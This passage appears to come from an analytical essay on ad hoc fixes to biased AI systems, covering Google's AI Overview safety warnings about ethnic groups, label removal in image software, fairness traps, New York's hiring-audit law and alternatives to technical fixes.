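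In August 2026, people noticed that Google's AI summaries gave safety warnings to users who said they were alone with a member of certain groups. When Tangermann and Christian (2026) searched for "I'm alone with an African" for *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, the summary told them to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. The headline of Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) sums up the version that caused a row in France. Google agreed that the results "aren't what they should be", and said the warnings were inconsistent and not unique to any one group.

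The inconsistent results make both the fault and the correction hard to judge. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026) reproduced the warning about Muslims but got nothing similar for Christians or Hindus, while other people reported warnings about other religions. Mitra, who researches search engines, thinks the results almost certainly vary with place, time and user, and that Google may also pick at random among possible answers.

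The answer about Muslims later changed. According to Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*, the new answer called being alone with a Muslim "completely normal, safe" and mentioned the controversy. Because the summaries draw on web pages, part of the improvement may have come from news stories about the scandal rather than from engineers' work.

Russian users noticed in late September that the answer about Uzbeks had switched from warnings to praise of their hospitality. But Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported in October that a search about an Avar, a member of a Caucasus people, still returned advice to go somewhere crowded or seek help. The difference is consistent with Google correcting the answers about each group after complaints, but a few searches by a tabloid can't establish that because the answers vary so much.

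Google could run a better test with little effort. It could put several hundred nationalities and religions into the same sentence, in several languages, run each search many times and compare how often a warning appears. In Lakatos's terms, a correction would be progressive if it also produced sensible answers about groups that nobody had complained about.

### Disagreement about what counts as fixed

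Most people would agree that an African visitor is no reason to call the police, but other complaints are harder to settle. In July 2026 users compared Google's answers to "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and "is it ok to only want a black doctor?". Katie Miller, a former communications director to the US vice president, called the difference "peak woke". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026), Google replied that the response came from particular web pages and promised to work on it.

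Some people think the two questions deserve the same answer. Others would cite the American trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care from Black doctors, and say that people have different reasons for the two preferences. Whether Google makes the answers identical or leaves them different, some users will think the fault is still there.

The US government took a side in such disputes in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, and cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings in its pictures. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements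 into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. They can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

Neither the order nor OpenAI's 2022 correction gives a reason to depict a Nazi soldier as Black, but they differ on a request for "a CEO". Most chief executives are men, so showing mostly men repeats an existing inequality, while showing women half the time misstates the current proportion. OpenAI chose the world's population as its standard, so it would count more women as an improvement. An official applying the order might consider the same pictures ideological manipulation. Grok's July instructions were also meant to correct what Musk saw as a bias, though many other people had seen none.

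When nobody agrees on a standard, the easiest way for a company to measure success after a scandal is by whether the complaints stop. This gives companies an incentive to satisfy the people who complain loudest.

### Why companies choose patches and keep them

The obvious reason for ad hoc corrections is speed. Removing a label or adding a sentence to a system prompt is quick, while retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Retraining can also introduce new faults, so the company has to test everything again.

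The cause may also be unknown. Kayser-Bril lists several possible explanations for the labels on dark-skinned characters. The training data may have included few Black people, the workers who tagged the pictures may have used racist terms, or the engineers may not have tried to make the model fair. Each would need a different repair, but blocking the output works whichever is true, which is an advantage in an emergency.

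Patches tend to stay in place because hardly anyone suffers enough from them to complain. One iPhone user did in 2019, writing on Apple's support forum that the software "can't find monkeys". But another photograph of a Black person labelled "gorilla" would make headlines around the world. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, suspected in 2023 that Google and Apple might already be able to tell primates from people but did not want to risk their reputations.

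It is also very hard to prove that a rare error will not happen again. Suppose Google wanted to be 95% confident that the app would mislabel fewer than one picture of a person in a million. If n test pictures produce no errors, the largest error rate p that is still plausible satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, this gives n ≈ 3/p, so Google would need about three million pictures without a mistake. Even at an error rate of one in a million, a billion pictures would contain about a thousand mislabelled people. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after 2015, calls such an error "the poisoned needle in a haystack".

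Recent models still sometimes label people as primates. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested several leading models on videos of people and found that when a model gave a person a degrading label, it was most often a primate. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found dehumanising pictures of Black people labelled "gorilla" in LAION, a huge collection of web images used for training, and argues that larger models and datasets make the problem worse. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that Gemma-3, a newer open model from Google, correctly described a portrait of an elderly man but called him a proboscis monkey when the picture was on its side and a gorilla when it was upside down. This was only one portrait, but few test sets would have included such a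 case.

### When a patch is the right response

Mitchell supported removing the gorilla label, "at least for a while". She weighed how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of repeating a racist insult, and in 2015 the harm surely mattered more. It would have been wrong to leave the label in place while engineers collected more photographs. Such a patch buys time, which is what Weinberg hoped technical fixes would do.

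Some patches can reasonably be permanent. If Google never again summarises the normal range for a liver test, people can still read the pages in the search results, and they may be better off without the summary.

But a patch can also hide a fault that matters elsewhere. Once Google Vision stopped showing "gun" at moderate confidence, outsiders could no longer see whether the service still scored dark hands higher for that label. Ordóñez asks how people can trust the same technology in other settings, and the New York Times notes that computer vision also helps to steer cars and find suspects. Developers could not safely remove the label "pedestrian" from a system that steers a car.

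Whether an emergency patch is justified therefore depends on what the company does next. For image software, a systematic repair starts with better measurement. Engineers long sorted skin into the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist devised in the 1970s to predict how skin reacts to sunlight. That scale distinguishes poorly among darker tones. In 2022 Google published a scale of ten tones, developed with the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, for testing its products. With it, engineers can compare error rates across all ten tones, add photographs where the errors are worst, retrain the model and test it again on pictures it has not seen. Face-analysis companies did something similar after *Gender Shades*.

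When a company applies a patch, it could also announce which test result would allow it to remove the patch. Google told the New York Times that it had improved its technology since 2015, but it kept the label switched off, so Photos users could not tell whether the repair had worked.

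## Whether fixes help or delay deeper change

Critics object even to technical fixes that work. Some argue that a system can meet every ethical test and still be wrong to use. Others argue that repairing systems distracts people from asking whether to build them, or that passing a test protects a harmful practice from criticism.

### A fairer way to turn old people into food

The best-known argument that fixes are insufficient is a satire, *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019). It describes an invented company that grinds old people into slurry and sells it as food substitutes. The company uses social-media data to find people with few friends, a second program to pick out those who look over 60, and drones to collect them.

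Keyes and colleagues pose as researchers who help the company become fair, accountable and transparent. They test the system on 900 photographs and find that it discriminates against white men. It selects 44.6% of cisgender white men, but 11.2% of cisgender African American women and 1.1% of white non-binary people. The engineers add data on 3,000 more people, which brings the rate for every group to between 41.2% and 56.9%. For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object. Relatives can appeal within 30 days, and if the company made a mistake, it offers them another old person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the facts used in its decision and the person's score on each.

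The mulching rate for white men is still 44.6% after the correction, so the company achieved fairness only by mulching more people in the other groups, which is an extreme case of levelling down.

The serious argument is that whether it is right to use a system depends partly on its purpose. Tests of fairness, accountability and transparency examine how a system pursues its purpose, so a system with a terrible purpose can pass them all. As Keyes and colleagues put it, "Sometimes the problem is not how the sausage gets made". *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) updates the satire with a language model that chooses whom to mulch and that users can steer towards any society's values.

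A defender of AI ethics can reply that the scheme violates the principle of avoiding harm, which most guidelines include. The satire therefore does not refute AI ethics as a whole. It is a stronger criticism of the technical tools, because researchers have produced hundreds of measures of fairness and very few of harm.

A fix can also be useful without being sufficient. Few real systems have a purpose as plainly evil as mulching. When a hospital chooses patients for extra care, the purpose is good, and correcting a biased label does a lot to make the system acceptable. Police face recognition is closer to the satire, at least for people who think the police should not have it. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) credit the technologist Nabil Hassein with first pointing out publicly that making the software equally accurate for all races is different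 from restricting its use.

### Five traps

Even a system with a good purpose can pass fairness tests and still treat people unfairly in use. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) attribute this to abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings, and identify five traps that result.

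The framing trap is the mistake of modeling only part of a system when the whole system is supposed to be fair. Suppose a risk score satisfies demographic parity by recommending pretrial jail for 20 of every 100 Black defendants and 20 of every 100 white defendants. If judges release 10 of those 20 white defendants but only 2 of those 20 Black defendants, they will jail 10 white defendants and 18 Black defendants, so the court's decisions will not satisfy demographic parity.

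The portability trap is moving a solution to a setting where its assumptions fail. Programmers value reusable code, and researchers have designed a "fair wrapper" to go around any classifier. But a tool built for hiring might equalise how often good applicants are wrongly rejected across groups, since a wrong acceptance leads only to an unnecessary interview. In a criminal court, a wrong flag can keep someone in jail, so the same tool would equalise the less important error.

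Engineers fall into the formalism trap when they treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. One example is software that checks hiring only against the four-fifths rule, which flags a group if its selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In American employment law, a low selection rate only starts the inquiry. The employer can then argue that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can argue that the employer refused a less discriminatory test that would have worked as well. The software leaves out these arguments.

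The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the people who use it. Courts punish for at least seven reasons, including deterrence, retribution and rehabilitation. A score that predicts reoffending is mostly relevant to another reason, keeping dangerous people locked up. Judges who see the score every day may start to give that reason more weight.

The solutionism trap is forgetting that the best solution to a problem may involve no new technology. For instance, before building software to predict who will miss a court hearing, someone should ask whether people miss hearings mainly because they are poor.

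Selbst and colleagues recommend that engineers include at least one social element, such as the judges' behaviour, in what they design and test. The drawback is that a tool fitted to one court has to be refitted for the next. Their examples are convincing but do not show how often engineers fall into each trap. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, add that researchers can become skilled at avoiding the traps one by one without facing the social risks behind them.

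### Does work on bias crowd out other reforms?

In *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Powles and Nissenbaum accept that bias is real but call it "a captivating diversion". They argue that mathematical puzzles about fairness have captured the attention of lawyers, ethicists and journalists as well as engineers. A company can benefit from admitting that its system is biased, because promising to repair the system implies keeping it. Each improvement counts as a victory, and nobody asks, "Should we be building these systems at all?"

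Abebe and colleagues give the example of a university that equalises admission offers between groups and may then feel less pressure to help improve high schools in poor neighbourhoods. Zajko compares this to an opportunity cost, the economic term for the value of the option not taken.

Technical fixes divert effort from deeper change only if the people working on them would otherwise have pursued that change. An engineer who stops working on fair admissions will not necessarily start campaigning for better schools. Critics who say fixes divert effort therefore need evidence that fixes reduce support for larger reforms.

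The best evidence comes from climate policy. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments on support for a carbon tax. People supported the tax less when they could also choose a nudge, which would enrol households in green energy unless they opted out. The researchers thought the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. They found that telling people how little the nudge would achieve helped restore support for the tax.

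Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment for AI, for example by asking people about a ban on some system and telling half of them that engineers could make it less biased. The closest is a 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who tested whether talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from present harms such as bias. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Policies may compete with each other more than worries do, though, because legislators have limited time and money.

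The history of face analysis counts against the strongest version of the diversion argument. After *Gender Shades*, companies improved their software, but campaigners also used the results to demand bans, and several American cities passed them. Andrus and colleagues observe that fairness researchers are increasingly willing to discuss cases, including police face recognition, where they would not want a technical solution. Valença and de Souza Santos found that engineers still write mostly about changing algorithms, but this is their job and does not show that they have stopped others from writing laws.

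Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, says that the most notable improvements have come from collective action by activists, technology workers, journalists and scholars, and that individual engineers rarely have the power to change a company's strategy. Those who protest often resign or lose their jobs. This seems right about the engineers, but credit is harder to divide in cases like face analysis, where the activists relied on computer scientists' measurements.

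### New York's audits of hiring software

A test can do harm if it makes a bad system look respectable. Green uses the term "ethics-washing" for companies that adopt the language of ethics to deflect criticism and regulation without committing to behave better. The legitimation argument is that official tests can have a similar effect. If a test covers only part of what can go wrong, a company that passes can present the whole system as approved, and reformers will find it harder to get people to listen.

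New York City's Local Law 144 is a case to test this against. Passed in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, it forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and, as *Pramana* (2026) notes, tell candidates about the tool ten business days in advance. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

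The auditor compares racial groups and the sexes by calculating

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, show that this measure can miss bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

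The law sets no minimum score, so an employer that publishes a very poor ratio can keep using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also do not specify whether the auditor should examine only the tool or the whole hiring process. An audit of the tool alone would fall into the framing trap.

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers, of which 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for applicants. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether it covers their tools. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but the public cannot tell whether most tools were reasonably fair by this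 measure or whether employers with worse results decided that the law did not apply to them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints.

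The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer could therefore escape notice by ignoring the law altogether. Enforcement may improve, as the law firm WilmerHale tells clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect the department to be more aggressive in general, helped by more money and staff.

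New York's audit test is narrow and many employers may have avoided it, but this does not show that a published audit has protected a discriminatory employer. The law expressly leaves applicants free to sue, and a good impact ratio does not exempt anyone from federal discrimination law.

There is better evidence that a test can narrow what people look for. Abebe and colleagues describe how the four-fifths rule began as a guide for spotting possible discrimination. Some practitioners now enforce the ratio strictly but don't consider other forms of bias. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. A city could reduce the problem by having inspectors choose the tests and requiring employers to register their tools, but a company would still have a reason to advertise the result as proof of more than the test measured.

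### The case for technical work

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) compares two studies he worked on. For the first, published in 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand answered job advertisements with invented résumés and found that a white-sounding name increased callbacks by 50%. The work took months of faxing applications and waiting by phones, and still could not show which employers had discriminated. The second study, which found the bias in the American hospital software, required only patient records and statistics.

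The remedies differed just as much. Training people to overcome implicit bias has a modest effect at best, Mullainathan writes, and the employers' bias has proved extremely hard to correct. A new label removed most of the hospital software's bias in tests. The researchers offered free help to health systems that used such software, and many accepted. Mullainathan estimates that the algorithm had affected about 100 million people, so correcting such a product can reach far more people than retraining one hospital's staff.

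Mullainathan chose a favourable example. The researchers had detailed records, the faulty label had an obvious replacement and the manufacturer cooperated. Amsterdam also had records and willing engineers, yet its correction failed. Mullainathan also makes the benefits conditional on "proper regulation", which he says the United States lacks. Such regulation would require companies to store the data they used to build and test an algorithm, and a well-funded agency would need trained auditors to examine it. New York passed an audit law without first setting up effective enforcement.

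Still, his comparison is a serious problem for anyone who wants to withdraw a biased system and do nothing more. He argues in *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, in Communications of the ACM, that a biased algorithm should make people worry even more about how humans have been making the same decisions. The algorithm usually learned from those decisions, and it is easier to inspect. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein add in a joint paper that using algorithms forces people to be specific, which exposes trade-offs between values.

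Abebe and colleagues give the example of aid to poor households. Suppose a city can help only one of two families. Help would reduce the first family's risk of eviction from 90% to 80% and the second family's from 40% to 10%. The city should help the second family if it wants to minimise the expected number of evictions, but the first if it wants to protect whichever family is in most danger. An official can promise to "help those in need" without choosing between these goals, but a programmer has to choose, and other people can then object to the choice.

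Abebe and colleagues also value technical work that discourages people from using technology. When US immigration officials planned an algorithm to predict whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society, computing experts told them that no method could do this reliably. The government later dropped the plan. This kind of argument can backfire, because people may respond to the claim that a tool does not work by building a better one. The sociologist Kevin Haggerty noticed this problem in campaigns against surveillance cameras. Critics who attacked the cameras as ineffective had no obvious reply if the cameras improved.

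A technical system can also draw attention to a larger problem. Los Angeles uses one to rank homeless people for scarce housing. Information from it contributed to a city strategy in 2016, and more funding for low-income housing followed. Abebe and colleagues do not claim that the ranking system caused the increase, but the system does not seem to have distracted the city from the shortage.

They do warn that diagnosing a problem is not the same as treating it. Americans know a great deal about mass incarceration and homelessness but lack the will or consensus to deal with them adequately. That lack is also a reason to make smaller repairs in the meantime, which Weinberg hoped would buy time. For example, a health reform that passes in ten years will not help a patient whom hospital software ranks too low this year.

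### Alternatives to a technical fix

Critics of technical fixes propose several other remedies, which act on different things and depend on different people.

| Alternative | What it changes | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Not deploying | Whether an organisation uses the system at all | The organisation or a legislature |
| Redesigning the institution | The procedure around the decision | The court, hospital or agency |
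| Participation | Who influences the design | The people affected, and an organisation willing to listen |
| Liability | What it costs to cause harm | Victims, regulators and courts |
| Substantive fairness | The inequality behind a decision and how much depends on it | Mostly governments |

Not deploying a system is the surest way to prevent its errors, if everyone complies. Some American cities banned police face recognition, but officers in Austin and San Francisco asked other police agencies to run searches for them, the *Washington Post* reported in 2024. According to cApStAn's *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues*, Powles and Nissenbaum want accountability bodies that are outside the companies and open to ordinary citizens, and a guarantee that society can always stop a harmful system.

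Developers could also ask earlier whether to build a system at all. In *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) present a set of tools that requires developers to show that AI would be more effective and desirable than the alternatives. They say the EU's AI Act takes the decision to build for granted. But they cite studies showing that people in industry seldom use ethics toolkits. A team hired to build a product also has little reason to conclude that the product shouldn't be built.

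Some good evidence supports redesigning institutions, at least in small ways. Many American courts use scores to predict which defendants will miss a hearing. Abebe and colleagues point out that people often miss hearings because they have no transport or are confused about the time and place. In New York City, Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that a clearer summons form reduced missed hearings by 13% and text-message reminders by 21%. Text messages are technology too, but here they changed how the court treated people instead of how it ranked them. Larger reforms, such as jailing far fewer people before trial, would need their own evidence.

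The evidence for participation is weaker. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients could change the variables in Smart Check but could not stop the experiment. Hollanek and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people without giving them real influence. Participation probably does most good when the participants have the power to reject a project.

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harms that no audit measures. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled a case for $365,000 after the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. *Pramana* claims the case established that existing American discrimination law covers AI hiring tools, but a settlement sets no precedent. In 2024 a federal judge let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim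 against Workday, which supplies hiring software to employers. Liability works only if people know they have grounds to sue, and the Comptroller found that applicants in New York were often unaware that AI had screened them.

The broadest alternative is Green's substantive approach to fairness, which starts with the inequality behind a decision and the harm an unfavourable decision does, before turning to whether an algorithm could help. Green offers this mainly as a way to choose among remedies, so no single experiment could show whether it works, and the larger reforms it recommends would take years to assess. The approach still allows technical fixes. A hospital that followed it would replace cost as the label its algorithm predicts, but would also try to enlarge the care programme, because a better label changes only which sick patients are left out.
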